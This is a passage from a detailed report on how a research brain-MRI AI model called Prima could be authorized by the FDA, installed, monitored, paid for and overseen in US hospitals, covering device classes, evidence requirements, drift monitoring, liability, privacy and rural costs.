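Triage software shows how the first two routes connect. In February 2018, the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts doctors to suspected strokes, creating a new class II device type. The FDA (2020) added that type to the federal regulations almost two years later. Because the first company's request had established the category, its competitors could then use the shorter route. The FDA (2020) cleared CuraRad-ICH, which checks CT scans for brain hemorrhages. It also cleared HALO, which checks CT scans for blocked brain arteries, 29 days after receiving the submission (FDA, 2021).

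Prima seems unlikely to need premarket approval as long as a radiologist reads every scan. If a company wanted Prima to report scans as normal without a radiologist's review, the FDA could reasonably demand much stronger evidence, because a missed tumor might go unnoticed for months.

### Urgency flags

Prima's priority score comes closest to the category "radiological computer aided triage and notification software", defined in section 892.2080 of the device regulations. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, this software notifies chosen clinicians that time-sensitive images are ready for review. It may not mark a location in the image or remove a case from the reading queue, and normal practice must remain the default for every patient. According to the FDA's product record, the software also may not reveal anything from its analysis beyond triage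 and notification.

A triage version of Prima would therefore have to hide its 52 scores and its heat maps. A radiologist would see a flag on the headache patient's scan but not the words "high-grade glioma". Moving flagged scans to the front of the worklist fits the class well, but moving apparently normal scans to the back might not, because those scans would no longer be handled in the default way.

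The maker must show that triage is effective, for example that clinicians review flagged images sooner. The Michigan test did not measure how soon clinicians reviewed images. The maker must also report the software's standalone accuracy, with enough cases from each important patient group and scanner type to calculate confidence intervals for each.

Makers of triage software have often set a goal of at least 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. As a rough guide, if a model's scores follow bell curves, the highest value that both can reach together is

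sensitivity = specificity = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

This gives 84% for Prima's overall mean AUC of 92.0% and 79%, just short of the goal, for its mean AUC of 87.7% on hemorrhage. In practice, the lower end of the confidence interval has to exceed 80%, so a hemorrhage flag would need a better model or a less demanding claim.

### The 52 diagnoses

Three other classes cover software that helps radiologists find or interpret abnormalities.

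| Section | What the software may do | Match with Prima | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 892.2060 | Characterize lesions as suspicious for cancer | Tumor scores, but Prima scores the whole study rather than one lesion | Readers perform better with the software |
| 892.2070 | Draw attention to parts of an image, without triage or a suggested diagnosis | Heat maps only | Readers perform better with the software |
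| 892.2080 | Notify clinicians about time-sensitive images | Priority score, if the diagnoses stay hidden | Triage is effective |
| 892.2090 | Detect, locate and characterize disease-specific findings | Closest match for the diagnoses | Readers detect or diagnose better with the software |

Section 892.2090 is the best fit because it covers many kinds of disease and names MRI. But it describes software that reports both whether a finding is present and where it is. If Prima's maker included the model's coarse heat maps, it would have to test how accurately they locate disease. If it left the maps out, the FDA might decide that software that gives only whole-study scores is a new type of device and ask for a De Novo request.

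The maker must also test the software with the people who will use it. If Prima were meant for general radiologists at community hospitals, a study of neuroradiologists in Ann Arbor would not be enough. The test scans should come from the usual mix of patients, with extra cases added only for groups that would otherwise be too small.

Prima's one-year test would meet only some of these requirements. The test included largely unselected patients and reported results by patient group and scanner manufacturer, but it covered only one health system, and no radiologist used the software.

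A reader study of all 52 diagnoses would require 156,000 readings if the FDA wanted 100 confirmed cases of each and 15 radiologists read every scan both with and without Prima. At 11 minutes each, the readings would take 28,600 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. The total could be much lower, because some patients have several of the diagnoses and each radiologist could read only a share of the scans. A study of hemorrhage alone with 200 scans would take only 1,100 hours under the same assumptions, so a company would have good reason to start with a few diagnoses and add others later.

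### Referral advice

None of the four classes covers software that suggests which specialist a patient should see. Prima's suggestions are a device function because they are based on images, and they would probably require a De Novo request or inclusion in a broader diagnostic product.

A simpler program that doesn't analyze images might avoid device regulation. The FDA's examples of software that is not a device include a program that uses a patient's age, sex and radiology report to list follow-up options, such as referral to a specialist. A hospital could take the diagnosis from the radiologist's signed report and look it up in the fixed table behind Prima's referral suggestions.

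That program would also have to meet the other conditions. It could suggest a neuroimmunology appointment for a patient with newly reported multiple sclerosis, but an alarm about a life-threatening bleed would still count as a device because the doctor would have no time to check the reasoning. The program would start only after the radiologist had finished, so it could not shorten the wait for a report.

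### Written reports

The same distinction applies to software that writes reports. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft summary for the radiologist to correct. It does regulate a program as a device if the program produces the findings from the images, as NeuroVFM and Neuro-VL do.

The FDA does not appear to have authorized any system that drafts reports on medical images yet. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's definition of generative AI as models that imitate their input data to create "derived synthetic content". Neuro-VL's reports fit that definition, but Prima's scores probably do not, although one version of Prima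 uses a generative model to extract the patient's history.

Two companies have received breakthrough designations for report-drafting software. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), Aidoc's First Read analyzes chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. Harrison.ai then announced its designation in November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). A designation gives the maker more contact with reviewers and priority review, but it does not allow sales. It suggests that the FDA is willing to consider such products, and the first company granted a De Novo request may create the device class that a brain MRI product could later use.

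### What the FDA has already cleared

The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) program in 2025, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Software for brain MRI usually has a much narrower task than Prima. For example, icobrain aria, which the FDA cleared in 2024, looks for the swelling and small bleeds that the new Alzheimer's drugs can cause. Diagnostic Imaging's October 2026 *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* included brain MRI software that may help predict whether mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's disease.

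Products for other parts of the body are closer to Prima in design. Aidoc has clearances for CT triage software that covers several conditions and uses a foundation model. The FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay in September 2026. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes it as a detection aid built on a foundation model. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that it finds lung nodules, collapsed lungs and abnormalities in the center of the chest, among other problems.

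These clearances show that software can be cleared through the 510(k) route even if it uses a foundation model or covers several conditions. They are weaker precedents for Prima's diagnoses, because triage software cannot name a disease to the radiologist and a detection aid points to an abnormality without characterizing it. No cleared product seems to offer a list of brain MRI diagnoses nearly as long as Prima's.

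Prima was tested on about 29,400 studies, far more than the tests behind typical triage clearances, which often include only a few hundred scans. But those smaller tests usually use scans from several hospitals and have radiologists establish the correct answer for each one. For an FDA submission, 500 carefully checked scans from ten hospitals could be more useful than another year of scans from Michigan's archive.

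Before applying for authorization, a developer can use the FDA's Q-Submission program to describe its product and planned studies and ask for feedback, including on which class the agency would choose. An early answer could keep a company from running a large reader study for the wrong type of claim.

### Changing the model after authorization

A hospital might want a newer version of Prima every year, but a significant change to a cleared device normally requires another 510(k). The main exception is a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and the tests each must pass. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new submission.

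For example, a plan might allow yearly retraining of Prima's hemorrhage classifier. It could require the new version to keep at least 90% sensitivity on 1,000 scans from five hospitals and lose no more than two percentage points of specificity. Adding a score for clots in the brain's draining veins would probably go beyond such a plan, and replacing Prima with Neuro-VL almost certainly would.

The first of these plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In June 2026, the FDA added rules for a class of quantitative imaging software with such plans. The software's makers must tell users that a plan exists, describe each change and the device's current performance, and provide a version history. Hospitals would need the same information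 about Prima, because the meaning of its flags might change when the model is updated.

### Dependence on outside language models

Prima's image-only version runs without any outside service, but the version that uses the patient's history depends on two OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini extracts the history, and text-embedding-3-small converts it into numbers. Prima's classifier was trained on the numbers that text-embedding-3-small produces. If OpenAI withdrew that model, even a better replacement could make Prima perform worse, because it would produce different numbers for the same sentence. The maker would have to retrain the classifier and test it again.

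Changes to GPT-4o-mini could be harder to notice. An updated version might keep the same output format but leave out old cancer diagnoses, which would change some of Prima's scores without causing an error message.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) discusses the wider problem of device makers building on models they can neither inspect nor control. The FDA expects the maker to evaluate the finished device, regardless of who supplied the model. The agency has asked how makers could detect and respond to outside changes to the model, for example through contracts with the supplier and technical controls. It has also suggested voluntary master files, in which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information that device makers could refer to in their submissions.

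Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sets out options for handling changes to a model. Depending on the change, a maker might record it in its quality system, follow a change control plan, or seek FDA authorization before making it.

The simplest solution for Prima is to drop the outside models, which would lower the mean AUC by only about two points. A company could also run a frozen open-weight language model on its own computers, but it would first have to retrain the classifier to work with that model.

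GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are a smaller problem. The Michigan team used them to summarize and label reports for training Prima, but they are not used to read new scans. If they were withdrawn, it would matter only when the maker wanted to retrain Prima, because a different model might label the same reports differently.

### Quality-system duties

A sponsor must also run a quality system, the set of procedures by which a manufacturer designs, tests and maintains a device. Since February 2026, the FDA's rules for these systems have largely followed ISO 13485, the international standard. The sponsor must document the design and its risks, control its suppliers, investigate complaints and correct the causes of failures. It must also report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused.

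University laboratories rarely work this way. Lyu and colleagues explain their design choices and publish ablations, but a manufacturer would also have to list foreseeable hazards, such as a study that arrives with half its sequences missing, and show that it had tested a safeguard against each. The special controls for all four radiology classes require this kind of hazard analysis. A company could do some of the work after the fact, but it might find it easier to rebuild Prima, or build a successor, under its own procedures.

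These duties last as long as the product is in use. If a hospital in another state reports a missed tumor, someone has to respond, and a doctoral student who has graduated cannot fill that role. This is one reason the lack of a company or licensee matters for Prima's prospects.

### Research use and the license

Researchers can study an unauthorized device under the FDA's rules for investigational devices. The University of Michigan's ethics board approved the Prima study as an analysis of existing records, the least demanding kind of research because it did not change patients' care. A silent trial would add little risk and may also qualify for an exemption for noninvasive diagnostic devices, provided that doctors confirm each diagnosis by an established method.

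For a live trial that reordered the worklist, the hospital's ethics board would have to decide whether the software posed a significant risk. If it did not, the trial could go ahead under the board's supervision with fewer federal requirements. If it did, the sponsor would also need FDA approval for the trial, known as an investigational device exemption. Triage with a radiologist still reading every scan might well fall into the lower-risk group, while automatic pages to surgeons could be harder to classify. Either way, the sponsor could not advertise Prima as safe or effective or sell it for profit.

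Prima's license is separate from FDA authorization. The MIT license on its code lets anyone copy, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice, and it provides no warranty. The phrase "for investigational use only" applies to the parameters that Prima learned from Michigan's patients. Without parameters, the code is of little use for reading scans.

| Activity | Code | Michigan's parameters | FDA position |
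|---|---|---|---|
| Test on stored scans | Allowed | Allowed | Research rules, usually light |
| Live clinical trial | Allowed | Probably allowed | Investigational device rules |
| Routine patient care | Allowed | Not allowed | Device rules apply |
| Sale to hospitals | Allowed | Not allowed | Authorization required |

Another hospital system could use the code to train its own parameters on its own scans. Michigan's restriction would not cover the result, though the FDA's rules still might. A company that won FDA clearance for Prima would still need the university's permission to use the original parameters. The university does not need a license for a model it owns, so only device law and its own policies limit what Michigan Medicine can do with Prima.

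### Hospitals that use their own models

It is unclear whether Michigan Medicine would need FDA authorization to use Prima only on its own patients. Software that a hospital makes can still be a device, because the legal definition depends on what a product is for. But people must submit a 510(k) if they plan to put a device into interstate commerce "for commercial distribution", and a hospital that never sells or shares its software can argue that it is not doing so.

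Federal rules also exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they make a device solely for use in their own practice. This exemption fits a neurosurgeon who writes a small program for one clinic better than it fits a health system with thousands of staff and several affiliated hospitals. The health system's case for the exemption would be even weaker if it sent the software's results to independent hospitals in the Upper Peninsula.

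Such a question could end up in court, as a dispute over laboratory tests did. In 2024, the FDA issued a rule that treated laboratories' in-house tests as devices. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025, reasoning that the tests are professional services, and the agency withdrew it. Hospitals might make a similar argument for AI, but software that can run unchanged in many hospitals looks more like a product than a laboratory's service does.

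Allowing hospitals to use their own models would help large academic centers, which have the data and staff to build and check them. It would do little for the rural hospitals that Gulani mentioned, which would have to get the software from someone else. Each hospital would also judge the evidence for its own model, leaving patients without an outside check.

### Proposals to loosen or tighten review

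Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, made the most direct recent attempt to loosen review. It petitioned the FDA to drop the 510(k) requirement for new products in all four classes in the table above if the maker already had a suitable clearance. The maker would have to monitor its products after release, train users and disclose more information. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* dates the petition to 22 October 2025. The FDA rejected it on 1 April 2026, 19 days before it would have been granted automatically by law.

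The petition could have helped a company that licensed Prima, but it would not have directly helped the University of Michigan, because the university has no known clearance in these classes. For software in the three detection and diagnosis classes, a clearance in any one of them would have been enough. For example, a company with cleared software for marking lung nodules on X-rays could have started selling diagnostic software for brain MRI without a new FDA review, as long as it met the other conditions.

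Harrison.ai defended the idea in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, arguing that American patients wait longer than others for useful tools. The company said it wanted to streamline review without reducing safeguards. Repeated submissions do delay improvements, and some errors appear only after the software has been used on patients from thousands of hospitals. A company with years of experience may also need less supervision than a newcomer.

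The FDA replied that experience with one product does not show that a company can test another properly. According to Carey, the agency looked at every device cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had put each submission on hold, partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of the companies already had clearance for similar software. This is good evidence that review finds weaknesses, but it covers only one type of product and does not show how many of the weaknesses would have harmed patients.

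The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists can easily notice when such software gets worse. A radiologist often does not know a patient's true diagnosis when the software gives its answer. If Prima failed to flag a small metastasis and the radiologist missed it too, the error might go unnoticed until the next scan. This objection seems to be the stronger one, because monitoring after release depends on someone finding the mistakes.

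Most of the public comments opposed the petition. AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition* reports that, if the FDA went ahead, the American College of Radiology wanted fewer companies and devices to qualify, clinically qualified users, more transparency and better FDA oversight of exempt products. Radiologists have a stake in who may use such software, but these conditions would also protect patients at hospitals without a specialist.

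The FDA opened a broader debate on 18 August 2026 by publishing a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It proposes judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action and by how serious the consequences of an error would be. A report that Neuro-VL drafted for a radiologist to edit would be fairly low on the first scale, but missing a brain hemorrhage would be near the top of the second. The paper is not policy, and it does not address whether its ideas would need new legislation. Covington notes that it also does not explain how the two scales relate to device classes I, II and III.

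The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists five kinds of clinical evidence in increasing order of rigor: retrospective tests, silent trials, encounters with standardized patients, clinicians' judgments of the output, and prospective studies. Not every product would need prospective studies, and Prima has only retrospective evidence so far.

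If the FDA required less evidence before authorization and more monitoring afterward, Neuro-VL could reach hospitals sooner, and the arrangement would suit a model that changes often. But it would also shift some of the risk to the first patients, and a single hospital could need years to measure how often a rare error occurs. This approach makes more sense for routine report wording than for urgent findings.

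The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wants flexible rules and supports the two-part approach to risk. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a system that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access, discourage investment and cause the United States to lose its lead in medical AI.

Formal rules for generative AI may be years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices that change over time in 2019, but did not finalize its guidance on change control plans for them until December 2024. At the same pace, guidance on generative AI would arrive in 2032. Until then, a company that wanted to sell Neuro-VL would have to agree with the FDA case by case on the evidence required. A company could sell a simple triage version of Prima by following existing rules.

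## Installing, paying for and monitoring the software in hospitals

Suppose a company has FDA authorization for a version of Prima, and a community hospital that does 20 brain MRIs a day wants to install it. The hospital would have to connect the software to its scanners, image archive (PACS) and worklist, decide who responds to its flags, test it on local patients and monitor it for as long as it runs. Medicare would probably pay nothing extra for this work. The cost per scan would be higher for a small rural hospital than for a large health system, which can spread the cost over many more scans.

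### Getting the right images to the model

Scanners and PACS exchange images in a standard format called DICOM. A routing program would copy each new brain study to the computer that runs Prima, but it must first detect when the study is complete. Sequences arrive one at a time, and a technologist may repeat a blurred one. If the router sends the study too early, Prima could score it without the contrast sequence that shows a tumor. The router could wait until no new images have arrived for, say, five minutes, but that is 100 times as long as the three seconds Prima takes to run.

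The transfer can also be slow if the model runs off-site. A study of 1,600 slices, each 512 by 512 pixels with two bytes per pixel, takes up about 840 megabytes. Without compression, sending it would take about a minute at 100 megabits per second and about 11 minutes at 10 megabits per second.

Lyu and colleagues did not face these problems, because they collected finished studies through a research database attached to Michigan's PACS, which Sectra supplies. A hospital with another supplier's PACS would need a new connection and need to test it.

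Sequence names differ between hospitals too. In *Automatic Classification of Head MR Series*, Reid, Gebre and colleagues (2025) write that operators type in these names, which are arbitrary and an unreliable guide to the type of scan. Software can often work out the type from other data in the file. *A clinical neuroimaging platform for rapid, automated lesion detection* uses a tool that identifies the type and plane of a brain sequence with over 99% accuracy.

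Contrast is harder to recognize. *Automated identification of MRI series using a hierarchical modular machine-learning pipeline* (Kujawa, Fernández‑Patón and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained and tested on 18,181 sequences of many parts of the body, taken from children with nerve-tissue tumors. The software distinguished T1-weighted, T2-weighted and diffusion images with 99.4% accuracy, but was only 84.1% accurate at telling whether a T1-weighted image used contrast. About 77% of those images did use contrast, so always answering "yes" would have scored nearly as well. The software also recognized only 44% of the localizers, screenshots and other material it was supposed to set aside.

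Prima takes in every sequence in a study, so nobody has to pick the right one for it. It lost little accuracy when the Michigan team removed the sequence names, but wrong names could still cause errors. A hospital could check this risk with little effort by running 100 studies twice, once with correct names and once with some of them swapped.

### Who gets the result and who acts on it

Prima's priority score has to reach the worklist before a radiologist opens the study. The software matches the score to the study by an identification number, and if a clerk has merged two records or corrected the number in the meantime, the score may go unmatched or attach to the wrong patient. How the score is displayed also matters, since reordering the list sped up reading in the hemorrhage studies but pop-ups did not.

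An unnoticed failure is more dangerous than an obvious one. If the connection breaks overnight, scans that Prima never analyzed look just like scans it has cleared. The worklist should therefore show "not analyzed" as a separate status so that radiologists can tell the two apart.

Alerts sent outside radiology need more planning. Prima can suggest a stroke neurologist or a neurosurgeon, but a community hospital may have neither on site. A neurosurgeon at another hospital who receives an alert may not know the patient, have access to the images or have authority to order treatment. If the alert goes to several people, each may assume another will respond.

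For most findings, alerting the radiologist on duty first would be safer. The hospital could give the radiologist 15 minutes to open the scan before the alert goes to a named backup, and let the radiologist call the treating doctor. This adds a step, but it keeps most false alarms away from surgeons. Suspected strokes may justify alerting the stroke team directly, because they are already waiting for the scan.

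### Local testing and alert thresholds

Christoph Wald, a senior official of the American College of Radiology, told Fornell that AI "does not necessarily work the way in your practice as it did" in testing before its release (*American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*). *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) recommends that hospitals first run a tool on their own stored scans, then try it with a limited group before switching it on for everyone. After that, it recommends assessing whether the tool is worth having and continuing to monitor its performance.

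The hospital in the example could start with 100 archived scans that show a hemorrhage and 300 that do not, including some of children, some from its oldest machine and some from short emergency examinations. A radiologist should reread them, because the original reports may contain mistakes.

The results would help the hospital choose its thresholds. It should raise a flag when the patient's probability of having the condition exceeds

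cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + benefit of a correct flag)

If the benefit of reading a bleed early is 20 times the harm of an unnecessary reordering, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. If the flag pages a surgeon, the ratio might be only 5 to 1, and the threshold would be 1/6, or 17%.

Prima's scores are not probabilities, so the hospital has to convert these thresholds into scores. In theory, the extra weight on positive cases in training multiplies the odds by the number of negative cases per positive one, which is 49 for a condition that affects 2% of patients. A probability of 4.8% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 20, or 0.05. Multiplying by 49 gives odds of 2.45, which correspond to a score of 0.71. The threshold for paging a surgeon becomes a score of 0.91. For a condition that affects only 0.2% of patients, even the lower threshold becomes a score of 0.96. The local test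 would show whether these theoretical cut-offs produce a tolerable number of flags.

### Monitoring after launch

A model's performance can decline even though the model has not changed. This is called drift. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* lists new scanners, altered protocols and a different mix of patients among the causes.

Some kinds of drift are easy to notice. Suppose the hospital does 600 brain MRIs a month, 12 of them with a hemorrhage, and Prima starts with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It would flag about 70 scans a month, normally varying by about 8 either way. If a new scanner lowered specificity to 78%, the monthly total would rise to about 140, and the staff would notice the problem within weeks.

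A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 70% would be much harder to see. Correct flags would fall from about 11 a month to 8, which is well within normal variation. The hospital can find the missed cases only by comparing Prima's output with the correct diagnosis, which often arrives late. A biopsy result, for example, may take weeks.

The radiologist's report is available sooner, so the American College of Radiology's monitoring registry, Assess-AI, relies on it. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each anonymized report, and the registry measures how often the software agrees with the report. Hospitals can then investigate disagreements. The college lists 12 uses that the registry supports, including hemorrhage, mass effect in the brain and obstructive hydrocephalus, but most of Prima's 52 diagnoses are not among them. The college says the registry also tracks scanners, protocols and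 software versions, and compares each hospital with similar ones.

Agreement with radiologists' reports is a useful warning signal but a poor measure of the software's accuracy, because radiologists also miss things. They did so in a study of brain aneurysms on CT, which Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes as important real-world evidence for AI assistance. *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* (O'Sullivan, 2026) gives a sensitivity of 84.6% for the software and 71.8% for the radiologists. The software found 55 aneurysms that radiologists had missed, an increase of 39%. These figures imply 195 aneurysms in total, of which both found 110, only the software found 55 and only the radiologists found 30.

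A hospital that graded this software against radiologists' reports would count the 55 aneurysms that only the software found as false alarms. If O'Sullivan's 78.2% accuracy figure is the share of the software's flags that were correct, the hospital would measure that share as only about 52%. The total number of aneurysms also seems to exclude those that both the software and the radiologists missed, so the sensitivities reported for both are probably too high.

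Reports become even less independent once radiologists can see the software's answers. If radiologists start to accept its mistakes, their reports will agree with it more often but be less accurate. The hospital could guard against this by having a second radiologist reread a random sample of scans each month without seeing Prima's output.

### Guidance and accreditation

In 2026, the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) issued their first practice guidance on imaging AI. It recommends an oversight group with clinical, technical and compliance leaders, a list of every AI tool and version in use, local testing, monitoring for drift, and rules for when to switch a tool off. Hospitals that follow similar steps can join the college's recognition program, ARCH-AI. AHRA, an association of imaging managers, says the program recognizes organizations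 that attest to having these safeguards, so a certificate is weaker evidence than an outside inspection. Formal accreditation may follow. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* cites a 2025 paper that gave spring 2027 as the expected date for approval by the college's council.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published broader guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers oversight, privacy, data security, monitoring, bias, staff training and confidential reporting of safety problems. It is voluntary, so hospitals don't have to follow it to keep their accreditation.

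### Conditional adoption for anti-amyloid treatment

In September 2026, a panel of neuroradiologists and Alzheimer's specialists gave conditional support to AI that looks for ARIA, the brain swelling and small bleeds that the new anti-amyloid drugs can cause. Doctors may pause or change treatment when they find these side effects. The panel wants a radiologist to check every result.

Imaging Technology News' *AI May Help Detect ARIA on MRI During Alzheimer's Therapy* (2026) reports a panel's estimate that treating 10% of Americans with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's dementia could add 7 to 8 million MRIs. That would be about as many neurological MRIs as the country now does, if they make up 20% to 30% of the 34.7 million total. At five scans per patient, the estimate implies about 1.5 million people on treatment, so it describes possible future demand rather than present demand.

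*AI 輔助阿茲海默症 MRI 異常偵測 提升患者治療安全性* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news summary, gives the evidence behind the panel's decision. AI raised sensitivity by about 16 percentage points for swelling and 10 points for small bleeds, while specificity fell by 3% to 9%. If 100 of 1,000 monitored patients had swelling, radiologists using the software would find about 16 more cases but also raise 27 to 81 more false alarms, assuming the fall is in percentage points. The panel judged this trade-off worthwhile because a missed side effect can be dangerous. Its conditions include standardized scans, local validation, training for radiologists, continuing audits and participation in patient registries.

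The case for adopting this software is stronger than the case for Prima. Doctors know which patients need the test and when, they usually have an earlier scan for comparison, and the result affects a specific treatment decision. Researchers have also measured how radiologists perform with the software. Prima has no score for ARIA and cannot compare two scans, but its developers could take the same approach by starting with one finding, one group of patients and a short list of conditions.

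### How many hospitals use AI, and why some stop

Poon and colleagues surveyed 43 American health systems in late 2024 for *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2025). They found that 90% had deployed AI for imaging at least in part, but few reported great success with it. Immature tools were a major barrier for 77% of the systems, cost for 47% and uncertain regulation for 40%. The sample is small and probably favors large, well-funded organizations.

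Far fewer hospitals take part in formal oversight. Radiology Business reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined ARCH-AI, and that four systems were fully live in Assess-AI.

There seems to be no national count of the tools that hospitals have dropped. False alarms are one likely reason for dropping them. Del Gaizo and colleagues (2024) studied a hemorrhage detector in a national teleradiology practice, where 2.7% of the head CTs showed a bleed. Only 21% of the detector's flags were correct, and radiologists took about a minute longer to read a normal scan that it had wrongly flagged. A hospital in that position pays for the software and also loses radiologists' time to false alarms. Hospitals may also give up a tool when a free trial ends, the supplier closes, or the one doctor who championed it leaves.

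### Who pays

For outpatients, Medicare usually pays one fee for carrying out an MRI and another for interpreting it. The interpretation fee is the same whether the radiologist takes 11 minutes or 8, and whether or not software helped. Prima suggests diagnoses that the radiologist is already paid to make, so its maker would find it hard to argue for a separate fee.

Medicare pays separately for some software that produces new information, such as an estimate of blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. Temporary billing codes for software that measures changes in brain MRIs have existed since 2024, but a code does not guarantee payment. For inpatients, Medicare pays a fixed amount per stay. It can add a payment for new technology, normally for no more than three years. In 2020, it approved up to $1,040 per patient for stroke alert software.

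Prima could still pay for itself if it made reading faster. A radiologist who reads 40 studies a day at a hypothetical $100 each could read two more after a 5% cut in reading time. Over 250 working days, the extra income would be about $50,000. A hospital that employs its radiologists would collect that income itself. But at many hospitals an independent radiology group collects the reading fees, so the hospital could pay for software that mainly benefits the group.

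Medicare may also take some of the savings by paying less. For 2026, it cut the doctor's-work portion of its fees by 2.5% for most services not billed by time, including reading scans, on the grounds that doctors become more efficient. If AI made radiologists much faster, further cuts would be logical.

Medicare's experience with mammography is an argument against paying a fee for every use of AI. Medicare began paying extra for computer-aided detection in the early 2000s, and most screening centers adopted it. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared mammograms from more than 300,000 women, some read with the software and some without, and found no improvement in accuracy. Medicare later included the extra payment in the price of the mammogram. Linking the fee to evidence of benefit would avoid repeating that mistake, though it would delay payment for tools that do work.

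### When the radiologist disagrees with the software

American courts have decided few cases about diagnostic AI, so ordinary malpractice law is the best guide. Under that law, a radiologist must act as a reasonably careful radiologist would. Overruling Prima is not negligent in itself, and a careful radiologist will do it often if most of Prima's flags are false. A radiologist who follows Prima can still be found negligent.

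Jurors may hold it against a radiologist who disagreed with the software. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave members of the public a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% when AI had also missed it. Telling participants how often the software was wrong made them more lenient. The study used short written cases rather than real trials, but its results give radiologists a reason to record why they rejected a flag and hospitals a reason to track false alarms.

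This pressure could also make radiologists order extra scans to protect themselves, which would add to the demand that Prima is supposed to relieve.

The hospital could face liability of its own if Prima flagged a hemorrhage at 2 a.m. and nobody opened the scan until 9 a.m., and the computer log would record the delay. Patients might also sue the manufacturer. Under Supreme Court decisions, they have more scope to sue over devices cleared through the 510(k) route than over devices with premarket approval.

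### Privacy and discrimination

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, allows a hospital to send scans to a software supplier for patient care without asking each patient, provided that the supplier signs a contract to protect the data. The supplier generally needs patients' permission to use identifiable scans in developing its own products.

Removing names may not make a head MRI anonymous, because software can rebuild the face from the images. In a 2019 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, face-recognition software matched 70 of 84 volunteers to their MRI scans. A hospital that shares scans for monitoring or retraining should therefore remove or blur the face as well.

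The version of Prima that uses patients' histories sends text to OpenAI's models, so the hospital or the supplier would also need a privacy agreement with OpenAI. Neuro-VL may be easier to keep inside the hospital because Zhao and colleagues built it on Qwen3-8B, a language model that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

A separate federal rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, bars hospitals that receive federal money from discriminating through the tools they use to support care decisions. Since May 2025, these hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. This duty probably applies to the history version of Prima, because a patient's history often begins with age and sex.

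The image-only version does not receive these facts directly, but Lyu and colleagues could estimate patients' ages from Prima's description of their scans with an average error of 5.6 years. Leaving age out of the input therefore does not stop the model from using it. It would be sensible for a hospital to compare missed cases between patient groups, whichever version it chose.

### Rural hospitals and the alternatives

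Most costs of installing Prima do not depend on the number of scans. If the license, the connections and the staff time came to $100,000 a year, Michigan Medicine would pay about $3.40 per brain MRI. A hospital that does ten a day would pay $27 per scan, and one that does two a day would pay $137. The smallest of these hospitals might also have no one to repair a broken connection at night. If 2% of its patients had a hemorrhage, it would see only about 15 cases a year, too few to test or monitor the software properly.

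Medicare might cover its share of the software's cost at critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, because it pays them according to their costs rather than at standard rates. In 2025, Congress also created a five-year, $50 billion fund for rural health that can support AI, among other technologies. But a grant that pays for installation will not necessarily pay for ten years of maintenance.

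Teleradiology may be a better use of a hospital's money than Prima, because a remote radiologist produces a signed report and Prima does not. However, the remote radiologist usually needs a license in the patient's state and may not have the earlier scans, and teleradiology draws on the same limited national supply of radiologists.

Hospitals could also combine their worklists in a shared regional service. Suppose ten hospitals each have one radiologist who can read 100 studies a day and receives 95, like the hospital in the earlier queueing example. If each hospital reads only its own scans, patients wait an average of 4.6 hours. If any of the ten radiologists could read any scan, the average wait would fall to about 24 minutes, according to the standard formula for a shared queue. Sharing the work this way would shorten waits nearly as much as cutting every reading time by 28%, without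 AI or additional radiologists.

Actual savings would be smaller, because not every radiologist can read every type of scan and the hospitals would have to connect their PACS. Rivals may also be reluctant to share patients and fees. But a regional service could later add Prima or a successor to its shared worklist, and it would have one technical team and enough cases to monitor the software. It would still have to test the software on each hospital's scanners before using it at that hospital.
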